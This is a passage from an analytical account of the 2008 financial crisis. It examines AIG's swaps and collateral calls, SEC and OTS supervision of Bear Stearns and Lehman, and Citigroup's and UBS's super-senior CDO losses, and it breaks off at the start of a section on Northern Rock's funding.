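Nearly all the damage came from the $78 billion of swaps on the super-senior slices of mixed CDOs, which eventually cost AIG more than $30 billion. In December 2005, Financial Products decided to stop selling these swaps because mortgage lending standards were falling, but by then it had about $80 billion of commitments. The managers of some CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007, so AIG's risk kept growing after it stopped selling.

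AIG could owe money long before any CDO missed a payment. Most of its contracts required it to post collateral if the CDO's market value fell far enough, and more if the rating agencies downgraded AIG. Its competitors, specialist bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac, could not offer these terms because insurance rules barred them from paying out before an actual loss.

The agreement with Goldman Sachs, AIG's largest customer for these swaps, let AIG ignore the first 4% of any fall in value as long as it kept a rating in the AA range. The table applies similar terms to a hypothetical swap on $1 billion of CDOs and assumes that a downgrade removes the 4% allowance.

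| Event | Market value of the CDOs | Fall in value | Allowance | Collateral AIG must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap begins | $1,000 million | $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| Prices slip by 3% | $970 million | $30 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Prices are down 20% | $800 million | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Agencies downgrade AIG | $800 million | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |

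In the last row, AIG must post another $40 million in collateral even though the price of the CDOs has not changed. If the CDOs eventually pay in full, AIG gets all of it back, but it needs the cash in the meantime.

By 12 September 2008, customers had demanded $23.4 billion in collateral from AIG, and it had provided $18.9 billion. On 15 September all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Demands rose to $32 billion that day, and AIG was $12.4 billion short.

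AIG had $1 trillion of assets but struggled to find $12 billion. Most of its easily sold assets were in its insurance subsidiaries, and according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, those companies' regulators did not let cash flow freely to the parent, which had about $9 billion. Investors were also refusing to renew AIG's commercial paper, and the insurance subsidiaries were losing about $21 billion on securities lending. On 16 September the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government assistance available to it eventually reached $182.3 billion.

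Joseph Cassano, who ran Financial Products, had often described the CDOs as "money good", meaning they would pay in full whatever their market price. In late 2008 a vehicle created by the Federal Reserve bought most of them for about 47% of face value. McDonald and Paulson found that none of the principal on these CDOs had been written down by then. By October 2014, write-downs had reached 12% of the original face value and affected 59% of the securities. Cassano was wrong, but prices had fallen much further in 2008 than the losses recorded by 2014. McDonald and Paulson concluded that AIG had both liquidity and solvency problems.

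### What the 2000 act left unregulated

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 denied the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, authority over most derivatives that large firms traded privately with one another. It also barred the SEC from requiring firms to register swaps on securities, though it could still pursue fraud. Derivatives law therefore did not require sellers of credit default swaps to report their positions or hold capital or collateral against them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008* found that neither officials nor market participants had adequate information about the risks in this market. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave the total size of its swap business without any breakdown, and the company first disclosed the swaps on mixed CDOs in August 2007.

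Better rules for these contracts would probably have helped. If AIG had always had to cover the full fall in value, its losses would have shown up sooner and the swaps would have been less attractive to sell. McDonald and Paulson pointed out that a loss AIG had not yet covered was in effect a loan from the customer. A rule requiring some collateral at the start would have limited how many swaps AIG could sell. Treating the swaps as insurance would have required reserves and prohibited the collateral terms that exhausted AIG's cash.

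Peter Wallison, a member of the crisis commission who dissented from its report, rejected this argument. He wrote that the commission never found evidence that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). He blamed government policies promoting home ownership. His claim about derivatives is hard to accept for AIG, given the size of the collateral demands.

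A more limited but stronger objection is that regulating swaps would have closed only one route to the risk AIG took. Selling a credit default swap on a bond is economically equivalent to borrowing money to buy the bond. Suppose a firm borrows $50 at 5% and buys bonds that pay 15%. It earns $5 a year if the bonds pay, and bears the loss if they default. The seller of a swap on the same bonds earns a $5 premium and bears the same loss. Counting AIG's swaps as bonds bought with borrowed money raises its assets at the end of 2007 from 11 times its equity to more than 16 times. A regulated bank could take the same risk by buying super-senior slices and keeping them, as Citigroup and UBS did.

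The act also exempted the contracts, not the firms that sold them, so it did not stop AIG's supervisor from asking how many swaps Financial Products had sold, or on what terms.

### The swaps that reduced banks' capital requirements

The largest part of the portfolio was $379 billion of swaps on corporate loans and prime mortgages, which AIG described in its accounts as being for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". Most of the buyers were European banks. A bank kept its loans and bought a swap on them, and its regulator let it hold less capital because AIG had promised to cover the losses.

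If a swap with AIG cut the risk weight on $10 billion of a bank's loans from 100% to 20%, an 8% capital requirement fell from $800 million to $160 million. No one had to hold the other $640 million, because AIG did not have to keep a reserve against the risk it had taken over.

These swaps did not bring AIG down. They lost about 0.1% of their face value in 2008, and AIG expected the banks to cancel them after adopting the revised international capital rules. But if AIG had failed, the banks would have lost the protection and fallen short of required capital. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed this among the reasons for a rescue. McDonald and Paulson doubted that it would have mattered much, because European regulators could have given the banks time to adjust.

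The buyers of AIG's swaps were supervised banks that followed their capital rules. As with the conduit guarantees, the rules required too little capital, in this case because they let banks rely on AIG's promise to pay even though regulators had not required AIG to back it. American banks could get similar reductions in required capital. Regulating more firms would have helped only if AIG had been required to hold capital against the swaps. Bank regulators could also have fixed the problem on their own by refusing to recognise protection from a seller without reserves.

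### What AIG's supervisor knew

AIG's parent company came under the Office of Thrift Supervision because it owned a savings bank, which opened in 2000 and had only about $1.1 billion of assets. A European Union directive then gave the agency a larger role by requiring foreign financial groups operating in Europe to show that a supervisor at home oversaw the entire group. The agency campaigned for recognition as AIG's group supervisor, telling the Europeans that it would carry out "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries", and obtained it in January 2007.

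Michael Finn, one of the office's regional directors, defended it before a congressional panel. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), he explained that Congress had given the office authority over parent companies mainly to protect the savings banks they owned. Financial Products had no dealings with AIG's savings bank. The swaps were unregulated, and European recognition had added nothing to the office's powers under American law.

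Finn also described a good deal of supervision. The office examined the parent every year and in 2004 began targeted reviews of its businesses, including Financial Products. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress testing and credit risk management. In early 2007 it recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its models because the subprime market was getting worse. In March 2008 it downgraded its own rating of the group.

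These warnings did not cover the main danger. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the office made a limited review of the swaps in July 2007, decided their risk was too small to measure, and put off a fuller one. A week later Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. The office's acting director, Scott Polakoff, told Congress in 2009 that his supervisors had failed to recognise how much cash the swaps could require. John Reich, an earlier director, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue—no idea" what AIG owed on them. Reich also said he had never been sure what authority his office had over Financial Products.

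In August 2008, New York Fed officials asked the office about AIG, and it replied that it was "generally comfortable" with the company's ability to raise cash. Within days a New York Fed analyst, who had no supervisory authority over AIG, wrote that the firm was under growing pressure. One of his six concerns was the collateral terms linked to AIG's rating. He deserves slightly less credit than the comparison suggests, because AIG had already reported large losses and the rating agencies had voiced their own worries. Still, by then an outsider could find the problem without new legal powers.

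The best time to act was from 2003 to 2005, when Financial Products was selling the swaps. It had officially stopped by the time the office wrote to the board in March 2006. A supervisor who understood the contracts could still have pressed AIG to buy protection of its own or to keep more cash at the parent company. Protection would have been fairly cheap while house prices were still high.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

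Before 2004 the SEC supervised only the brokerage units of the five big independent investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. These firms also faced possible restrictions on their European business under the European directive that affected AIG. In 2004 the SEC offered them a way to comply through the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A firm that joined accepted SEC supervision of the whole group, and in return its main brokerage unit could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula.

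After Bear Stearns collapsed, Congress received a detailed account of the programme in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). Each group had to:

- calculate its capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, and warn the SEC if this fell, or was likely to fall, below 10%
- be able to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing
- keep a reserve of cash and easily sold securities, set at $10 billion for the larger firms and $5 billion for Bear Stearns
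- maintain documented risk controls, and open the books of the parent and its unregulated subsidiaries to inspectors.

The programme did not limit leverage, the ratio of total assets to the owners' money. The SEC missed an opportunity to cap the groups' borrowing, but it did not abolish an existing cap in 2004, as critics often claim. The 15 to 1 limit they cite applied to brokerage units, not whole groups, and the units could choose a different test.

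About 25 people ran the SEC's programme, which covered five firms with combined balance sheets of about $4 trillion. Three monitors followed each firm, mainly through meetings and financial reports, and seven inspectors covered all five. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections from one part of the agency to another, and eighteen months later the new inspectors had not completed any. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before finishing its initial inspections of them.

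### Bear Stearns obeyed the rules and collapsed

At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, so its assets were about 33 times its equity. A 3% fall in their value would have wiped out the equity. The firm was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, so on any morning lenders could demand nearly a fifth of what it owed.

Bear Stearns still exceeded the 10% capital standard because the standard weighted assets by risk. If equity is 3% of assets and the risk-weighted ratio is at least 10%, weighted assets are at most about 30% of total assets. This calculation is rough, since some debt also counts as capital, but it shows how much the ratio depended on the weights.

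Bear Stearns also had four times the cash and easily sold securities that the SEC required. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders stopped renewing even loans secured on good collateral, and the firm ran short of cash within days. JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC's one-year test had assumed that firms could always borrow against good securities. From November 2006, Bear Stearns itself was developing a 60-day test without this assumption and looking for lenders who would commit in advance to lend.

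The inspector general found that SEC staff had seen many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses. They knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and at times exceeded the firm's own limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence. The staff did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage. Albert Kyle, an outside finance professor, found no sign that they had required the firm to raise more capital before March 2008, or even informally pressed it to do so.

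The division that ran the programme called the report "fundamentally flawed", though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. It said the inspector general had relied on informal notes by junior staff, and that no international standard had prepared firms for the loss of secured borrowing. It compared its work to building a ten-foot levee where the standard was eight feet, then facing a fifteen-foot flood. The inspector general did not claim that the supervisory failures had caused the collapse.

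Cox blamed the law, because Congress had not put the programme in statute. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), issued on 26 September, he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme. He closed the programme the same day. It had no independent firms left to supervise because Bear Stearns had been sold, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

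### Lehman after the warning

Lehman entered 2008 with assets about 31 times its equity. Like Bear Stearns, it used overnight loans to fund mortgage assets that it could not sell quickly. Officials had six months to learn from Bear Stearns before Lehman failed. The New York Fed and the SEC sent teams to the four remaining investment banks in March 2008, and the Treasury sent staff that spring. The SEC had never before had staff at the firms full-time.

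In June the Federal Reserve tested whether each firm could survive losing its unsecured borrowing and part of its repo. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came out relatively sound, while Merrill Lynch and Lehman failed. Lehman passed its own tests with billions of dollars to spare.

The two agencies worked on these tests together but accused each other of withholding their conclusions. Federal Reserve staff thought the SEC's staff lacked the background to judge the data. Cox said the Federal Reserve was reluctant to share information because it feared that firms would be less open if the SEC might use what they said in enforcement cases. The agencies signed an information-sharing agreement in July, about two months before Lehman's bankruptcy. Bernanke told Congress that the Federal Reserve was at the investment banks mainly as a lender,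 not as a regulator.

Officials knew about Lehman's weakness by June 2008, but neither agency had a clear legal duty to make the parent company fix it. The agencies encouraged the firms to borrow for longer periods and rely less on commercial paper. Lehman reduced the share of its repo that lenders could withdraw at a day's notice, but not by enough. Stronger powers might have helped, but raising capital or selling mortgage assets was far harder that summer than it would have been two years earlier.

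### Gap in the perimeter or failed supervision?

William Dudley, who became president of the New York Fed in 2009, called the lack of "effective consolidated supervision" over AIG a critical factor in its collapse. Proponents of the perimeter explanation take this to mean that no suitable agency had the authority to provide it. Those who favor the rival explanation can reply that AIG already had plenty of supervisors. The U.S. Treasury counted regulators in 20 American states and more than 130 foreign governments, as well as the Office of Thrift Supervision.

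One way to separate the two readings is to ask what would have changed if Congress had given each agency full legal power over the parent companies in 2004. At AIG, probably little would have changed. The Office of Thrift Supervision thought the risk in the swaps was too small to measure, so it would have had no reason to order AIG to reduce it. It already had enough access to examine Financial Products and criticise it to the board. The better argument for a gap is that Congress had given the job to the wrong agency, one that existed to protect savings banks and had few reasons to become expert in derivatives. Fixing that would require a law that changed who supervised AIG and for what purpose, since AIG already had a supervisor.

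Legal power would have helped the SEC more, because its staff had noticed the risks at Bear Stearns and could have demanded more capital without worrying that the firm would leave the programme. But Cox's explanation would be more convincing if the SEC had asked Bear Stearns for more capital and been refused. Leaving would also have hurt the firm, which needed a recognised supervisor to do business in Europe. And the SEC had modelled its capital standard on the one for bank holding companies, so moving Bear Stearns under the Federal Reserve in 2004 would have given the firm a leverage limit and access to emergency loans, but much the same risk weights.

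On this evidence, AIG's swaps fell into a gap in the rules, and Bear Stearns was mostly a case of weak rules and passive supervision. Lehman was closer to a gap than Bear Stearns was, because by 2008 officials understood the danger but were unsure who could compel the firm to act.

The European directive suggests that supervision in name can be worse than none. American groups without a recognised supervisor at home faced extra capital charges in Europe or had to set up a separate holding company there under European oversight. European authorities waived these requirements because the Office of Thrift Supervision and the SEC had undertaken to supervise each group as a whole. The Office of Thrift Supervision then told Congress that European recognition had given it no new powers, and the SEC assigned about 25 people to the work.

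## Citigroup and UBS: large losses on assets the rules treated as nearly riskless

Citigroup and UBS were both regulated banks. American examiners worked in Citigroup's offices all year, and a single agency, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, supervised UBS. Both banks still needed rescue in 2008 after heavy losses on American mortgages. Much of the losses came from super-senior slices of CDOs, the kind of debt AIG had insured.

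### Why the banks kept the safest slices

A bank earned a fee for arranging a CDO but had to keep any slices it could not sell. The super-senior slice was often the largest, and it paid the least because almost everyone thought it could not lose money. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of its investigation of UBS, explains that the low yield made these slices hard to sell. Towards the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only because arrangers such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super-senior slices.

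An invented example shows why a bank would do so. A bank earns $10 million for arranging a $1 billion CDO. The super-senior slice is $700 million and pays 0.2 percentage points a year more than the bank's own cost of borrowing. Outside investors want another 0.2 points a year. Over five years, that extra return comes to about 1% of the slice, so the bank would have to sell it for about $7 million below face value and lose most of its fee. If it keeps the slice, it keeps the whole fee and earns another $1.4 million a year.

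Whether $1.4 million is a good return depends on how much capital the bank must hold. If it must hold 8%, or $56 million, the return is 2.5% a year, which few shareholders would accept. If it must hold 1.6%, or $11.2 million, the return is 12.5%.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, found similar reasoning there. Its *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008) says that Citigroup had kept super-senior slices because selling or hedging them would have reduced its income.

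### How little capital the rules required

In 2001 American regulators cut the risk weight on the top-rated slices of securitizations to 20%. A bank that guaranteed such a slice instead of owning it could need even less capital, because the 2004 rule on conduits counted only a tenth of a short-term liquidity guarantee. The table applies these rules, with an 8% capital requirement, to $10 billion of exposure.

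| Exposure | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company loans | $10 billion × 100% × 8% | $800 million |
| AAA slice, owned as a long-term investment | $10 billion × 20% × 8% | $160 million |
| AAA slice, covered by a short-term liquidity guarantee | $10 billion × 10% × 20% × 8% | $16 million |

UBS held its slices in its trading book, which is supposed to contain assets a bank can sell quickly. Capital requirements there depended on value at risk (VaR), the bank's own estimate, based on past prices, of the ten-day loss it would exceed only 1% of the time. International rules required a basic capital charge of at least three times VaR.

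Suppose the price of a super-senior slice usually moves by 0.01% a day. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the ten-day figure is 0.01% × √10 × 2.33, or about 0.07%, and three times that is about 0.22%. On $50 billion of slices, the charge would be about $110 million. The example leaves out a separate charge for risks specific to each security, so the true requirement may have been higher. The Swiss commission did not publish the actual amount, but called it small and in line with international practice.

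The method suits shares or currencies, whose prices move every day, so past moves give some idea of how far they can fall. A super-senior slice can hold a steady price and then suddenly start to lose value, so its past prices are a much poorer guide to its risk. In this case, those prices also came from a period when American house prices were rising.

### How $50 billion went missing from UBS's risk reports

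UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. About $21.7 billion came from super-senior slices. The rest came mainly from highly rated securities held by the desk that invested the group's spare cash, and from Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business UBS had set up for itself and wealthy clients.

UBS's super-senior position kept growing in the first half of 2007 and reached $50 billion just before the crisis, although some competitors had begun cutting back in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's managers had also seen signs of trouble in the housing market, but in the spring of 2007 they were still considering a request for higher risk limits. The Swiss commission found no evidence that they had knowingly endangered the bank to earn bonuses. It concluded that they believed the position was safe, and that senior management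 did not know its size until August.

UBS based its main risk reports on VaR. It treated the slices as neutral in its VaR model, meaning they added nothing to measured risk, so the reports left them out. For most business lines, the bank also had no ceiling on the face value of such positions. A ceiling would have limited them even if the model was wrong.

Hedging also hid the positions from senior managers, who saw subprime holdings only after hedged positions had been subtracted. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses, yet UBS counted the whole position as hedged and left it out of the figures. Even on all $50 billion, hedges of this kind could have paid at most 4%, or $2 billion. UBS bought other hedges from specialist bond insurers and did not allow for the likelihood that a fall in the CDOs would weaken the insurers too.

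A limit on the size of UBS's balance sheet might have caught what the risk reports missed. Senior managers discussed one as early as 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year. The group also lent to every trading desk on the same cheap terms, whatever the desk bought. The CDO desk could borrow at rates that reflected UBS's high credit rating and invest in slices that paid only slightly more.

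UBS also had people who could have corrected the mistake. Its research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect losses on AAA securities. Internal auditors mentioned at a meeting about losses at Dillon Read that AAA slices of CDOs could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

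### The Swiss commission on its own supervision

The Swiss commission, which had itself supervised UBS, wrote, "Even the relevant supervisory authorities failed to recognise the imminent risks in time," but did not explain why. The same paragraph says that virtually every other market player had made the same errors, and the commission twice wrote that no one could have foreseen how the subprime crisis would unfold in practice. That may be true, but it does not explain why nobody noticed a $50 billion position in one kind of security.

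The investigation started from UBS's own inquiry and confirmed the bank's conclusions in all relevant respects. The commission found that UBS had violated the duty of proper business conduct in Swiss banking law because it had not correctly assessed or adequately limited its risks, but it took no action against the bank's current leaders. It published the findings on 16 October 2008, the day the Swiss authorities announced their rescue of UBS.

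The duty that UBS violated was already in force while the position grew. The commission could have used it to make the bank report its holdings without subtracting hedges, or to question a hedge that covered 2% of a position. It is less clear that the commission would have insisted on a balance-sheet limit, since even in September 2008 it considered the bank's decision not to have one a legitimate business judgement.

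UBS was therefore mostly a case of weak rules and a supervisor without the necessary information. The bank's own managers lacked a usable total, so an official reading their reports would not have found one either. The supervisor could still see that the balance sheet was growing and could have asked which assets accounted for the growth. It would have had little time to act on the answer, because UBS was still building the position a few months before the market closed.

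### Citigroup's exposure rises from $13 billion to $55 billion

On 15 October 2007 Citigroup said its investment bank had $13 billion of subprime exposure. On 4 November it disclosed $55 billion. The difference came mainly from $43 billion of super-senior exposure, which Citigroup later broke down in sworn answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010).

| Part of Citigroup's subprime exposure | Approximate amount |
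|---|---|
| Exposure already announced in October | $13 billion |
| Super-senior slices of CDOs | $18 billion |
| Commercial paper backed mainly by super-senior slices | $25 billion |

The amounts are rounded and come from different documents, so they add up to slightly more than $55 billion.

The $25 billion began as guarantees called liquidity puts. Citigroup's brokerage unit arranged CDOs that funded their super-senior slices by selling commercial paper, and Citibank guaranteed this paper much as banks guaranteed the paper sold by conduits. When the market for the paper closed in August 2007, Citibank had to fund it and became exposed to the super-senior slices behind it.

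Citigroup's directors saw the larger figures before the public did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later obtained a slide prepared for their risk committee on 15 October. It listed the $13 billion, "an additional" $16 billion of super-senior slices, and $27 billion of puts, and described subprime exposure as slightly down from the previous quarter. Charles Prince, the chief executive at the time, told the commission that people inside and outside the bank had seen the super-senior positions as fundamentally different from subprime assets that were already losing money.

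Citigroup's risk tests supported that belief. Until September 2007 it carried most of the slices at full face value, because similar AAA slices were selling for about that much. The first of its three stress tests replayed three-month market movements since the late 1990s, and the second combined the worst movement for each kind of risk. Both showed no losses on the super-senior slices, which had never lost value in that period.

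The third test relied on risk managers' judgement and was meant to represent an event with a probability of 3 in 10,000. It assumed that the extra yield investors demanded on the slices would rise by up to half. If that extra yield started at 0.2 percentage points, as in the example above, a rise of half would add 0.1 points a year, or about 0.5% of the price over five years. On $43 billion, the loss would be about $215 million.

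Citigroup considered the puts' capital treatment from the start. A 2002 internal memo described the capital that regulators were expected to require for them. Prince said he could not recall Citigroup creating a product specifically to avoid capital requirements, but he agreed that the memo appeared to describe an effort to obtain favourable treatment. If the 2004 rule for short-term liquidity guarantees applied in full, $25 billion of puts on AAA slices would have required about $40 million of capital.

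### What fifty examiners saw

The OCC (2010) told the crisis commission that from 2005 it had an average of about 50 examiners resident at Citibank, who could call on economists and other specialists from Washington. It said the examiners knew about the liquidity puts but considered the risk low, because the slices had high ratings and the guarantees resembled others that had caused no trouble.

The OCC blamed part of the failure on the limits of its authority. Citibank made up less than half of Citigroup's assets before the crisis. The SEC was the primary regulator of the brokerage unit that arranged the CDOs, and the Federal Reserve oversaw the parent company. The law restricted the OCC's ability to examine these related companies, and its examiners had no direct knowledge of the mortgages behind the CDOs. The first puts covered high-quality assets, but riskier subprime securities came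 in later while the ratings stayed high.

This was a real obstacle, and Bernanke similarly complained that no single regulator could see the whole of a large banking group. It does not fully excuse the OCC, because Citibank itself had promised to fund the paper. Even without access to the brokerage unit, an examiner could have asked Citibank what it had guaranteed and whether anyone had checked the assets since it signed the guarantee. Prince believed that before 2007 Citigroup had no tools of its own for evaluating the mortgage securities inside CDOs and, like other banks, relied on ratings.

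Examiners had a clearer view of the London trading desk that later built up some of the directly held slices. In the autumn of 2005 an OCC examiner joined a two-week Federal Reserve review of the desk. His memo, Vourvoulias (2005), *Citibank London Correlation Book October-November 2005*, records that the business had grown faster than its systems and that managers had not heeded warnings from the bank's auditors. The desk had lost about $45 million that year, much of it through errors in models and bookkeeping. One trade was entered wrongly on a spreadsheet in 2002 and went wrong again when staff moved it to a new system. The desk also admitted that its pricing method worked badly for super-senior slices.

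The desk had stopped taking new business by then, and Vourvoulias recommended another examination once the desk resumed. According to the OCC, managers responded to its criticism by curtailing trading and replacing people. In 2006 and early 2007 the desk grew again, this time by arranging CDOs from credit derivatives and keeping the super-senior slices, reportedly after Citigroup capped the equivalent business in New York. The OCC returned in the first quarter of 2007 and judged the risk high, but the exposure was already considerable. Just before the OCC sent its findings, Citigroup appointed a new head of the desk whom the examiners trusted. Later that year the exposure turned out to be much larger than the risk reports had shown.

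Federal Reserve examiners Arya, Sexton and colleagues (2005) were less concerned in a different review, *Product Memo for the Discovery Review of Citigroup's Complex and Illiquid Products*. They described the bank's valuation process as "well-disciplined", like those of UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse First Boston, and rated some of its controls among the best they had seen. Their review did not include CDOs. Comparing banks with one another is a sensible way to find one that lags behind, but it could not reveal a mistake that all the banks were making.

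### A bar on acquisitions, and its removal

In *Citigroup*, a case study of the bank and its regulators, the law professor Arthur Wilmarth describes how the Federal Reserve and the OCC barred it from large acquisitions in 2005 until it improved its compliance and risk management. The bank had been through several scandals, including its financing of Enron and WorldCom. The regulators lifted the bar in 2006, and Citigroup quickly bought a series of firms in America and abroad. According to Wilmarth, the bar was apparently the only meaningful constraint that regulators imposed on the bank before it collapsed in late 2008.

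The bar shows that regulators could stop a very large bank from doing something profitable. But it covered Citigroup's purchases of other companies, not its CDO business, which the bank had decided in late 2004 to expand. According to the closing dates Citigroup gave the crisis commission, 11 of the 17 CDO vehicles whose commercial paper made up the $25 billion had closed before the bar began in March 2005, and another five closed between April and November of that year. The OCC acknowledged that its own enforcement actions of the period, which dealt with legal compliance and with transactions like Enron's, did not constrain the CDO business either.

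### The letter of February 2008

The OCC made its strongest criticism on 14 February 2008, in a confidential letter to Vikram Pandit, Prince's successor. The letter followed two OCC examinations prompted by the losses in the second half of 2007. The examiner in charge, John Lyons, wrote that the board and senior management had not ensured effective and independent risk management. Risk managers either lacked the authority to restrain the business or failed to use it, and the bank had relied too heavily on credit ratings.

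Citigroup's New York CDO desk had a limit on super-senior slices, but its London desk had none. When London asked for new limits to support its change of strategy, risk managers "stood down" because senior business managers favoured the request. The mortgage trading desk understood subprime loans well and escaped significant losses, while desks without that knowledge were allowed to accumulate losses. The problem extended beyond mortgages, as Citigroup's limit on loans it was in the process of selling to other lenders rose from $35 billion in June 2005 to $100 billion in March 2007.

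Lyons also linked the losses to the end of earlier restraints. He wrote that after regulators lifted their formal and informal agreements, attention to risk and compliance gave way to expansion and profit. If he was right, the agreements had some effect on behaviour while they lasted, even though they were aimed at other problems.

Some of these conclusions required hindsight, but examiners could have seen from the bank's rulebook that the London limit was missing at any time after the desk began keeping super-senior slices. The OCC had also lowered its rating of Citibank's capital at the end of 2006, because the bank's capital was falling relative to its total assets.

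Investors could not read the letter, so it did not warn them. Eight days after the letter, Pandit attested in Citigroup's annual report that the bank had full control over its finances and that its valuations were reliable (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011).

### The rescue, and Geithner's view of his own authority

The Treasury put $25 billion of capital into Citigroup on 28 October 2008 and another $20 billion on 31 December, according to the chair of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bailouts. On 23 November the Federal Reserve also agreed to lend against a pool of the bank's assets if losses became large enough. According to Wilmarth, Citigroup received $500 billion in guarantees and emergency funding on top of the $45 billion of capital. No other bank received as much support.

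Citigroup wrote down more than $130 billion on loans and investments between mid-2007 and the end of 2009. Its super-senior exposure was $43 billion, so even a total loss on it would have accounted for only a third of the write-downs. A better capital rule for CDOs would have left the bank stronger, but would not have prevented its losses on corporate loans or on mortgages it had made itself.

The New York Fed, which Geithner ran from 2003 to 2009, supervised Citigroup's parent company. He told the crisis commission in 2010 that he did not think regulators had done enough "with the authority we had" to contain the risks at Citigroup. According to ProPublica's *Geithner Book: I Should Have Paid More Attention to Citigroup's Woes*, he wrote in his 2014 book that one of his key mistakes was not realising how weak the bank's capital was. A 2009 Federal Reserve review also called the supervision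 of Citigroup "less-than-effective", although the team was well qualified.

In a private session with the commission in November 2009, Geithner described the growth of banking outside the banks as the simplest way to understand the regulatory failure. But he did not claim that he had lacked the legal power to act in Citigroup's case.

### What the capital rule allowed, and what an examiner could have stopped

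Regulating more firms would have done little to limit the super-senior losses at either bank. UBS was already regulated, as were Citigroup's parent company and two of its subsidiaries, Citibank and the brokerage unit that arranged the CDOs. Bank rules didn't cover the vehicles that issued the commercial paper, but they did cover Citibank's guarantee. This leaves open how much to blame the rules and how much to blame the supervisors.

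| Practice | What the capital rule allowed | What a supervisor could have done |
|---|---|---|
| UBS and Citigroup kept super-senior slices | Very little capital, and no ceiling on the amount | Press for a limit or more capital, against the official estimate of the risk |
| UBS dropped partly hedged positions from its reports | Did not govern what managers saw | Require reports of positions before hedges |
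| Citibank guaranteed CDO paper without examining the mortgages | A low charge based on ratings | Make Citibank examine what it had guaranteed |
| Citigroup's London desk had no super-senior limit | Did not require one | Stop new deals until the bank set a limit |

In the first row, the rule was the larger problem. An examiner who demanded 8% capital against AAA slices in 2006 would have contradicted the published rule, the rating agencies and the practice of every comparable bank. Such a demand was still possible, since Citibank had already promised the OCC that it would hold more capital than the legal minimum. But part of that promise was a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, and assets with a weight of 20% barely affected it. Citibank met the target comfortably at the end of 2006 and paid spare capital to its parent, Citigroup, as dividends. In 2008 and 2009 the OCC made Citigroup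 put capital back into the bank.

Supervisors could have addressed the other three practices without disputing the risk weights, through ordinary work such as asking for a complete list of positions or insisting on a limit. Examiners had curtailed the London desk in 2005, so they had enough influence to do it again. In these cases the evidence supports the rival explanation, that supervisors failed to oversee firms that were already regulated. At UBS, however, the supervisor first had to discover that there was something to ask about.

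How much this would have saved depends on when examiners acted. Of the 30 CDOs behind Citigroup's $18 billion of directly held slices, 27 closed in 2006 or 2007, including 11 in March 2007 or later. A strict limit at the start of 2006 could have prevented most of these deals, and one imposed after the OCC's early-2007 examination could have prevented about a third. Neither limit would have done much about the $25 billion of guaranteed paper, because 16 of the 17 vehicles behind it already existed by the end of 2005. To reduce those losses, examiners would have had to make Citibank control what the vehicles' managers bought later, when they replaced older securities with mostly subprime ones.

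## Northern Rock and RBS: funding risk that supervisors did not measure

Bad mortgage securities caused much of the damage at Citigroup and UBS. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, held mostly sound loans. It made no subprime mortgages, and it reported that its borrowers fell behind on payments at less than half the industry's average rate. It needed a rescue in September 2007 because other institutions would no longer lend to it.

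### Long mortgages, short borrowing

Northern Rock began as a building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers. It became a bank in October 1997 with £15.8 billion of assets. By the end of 2006 it had £101 billion, 86% of it in home loans. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) ranks it as the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender by 2007. Over the same years, retail deposits, the savings of ordinary customers, fell from 63% of its funding to 22%. Most of the rest was wholesale funding, borrowed from financial institutions and markets.

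| Source of funding, end of 2006 | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Securities backed by its mortgages | 40% | £40 billion |
| Other wholesale borrowing | 24% | £24 billion |
| Retail deposits | 22% | £23 billion |
| Covered bonds (backed by mortgages that stay with the bank) | 6% | £6 billion |
| Capital and other liabilities | 8% | £8 billion |

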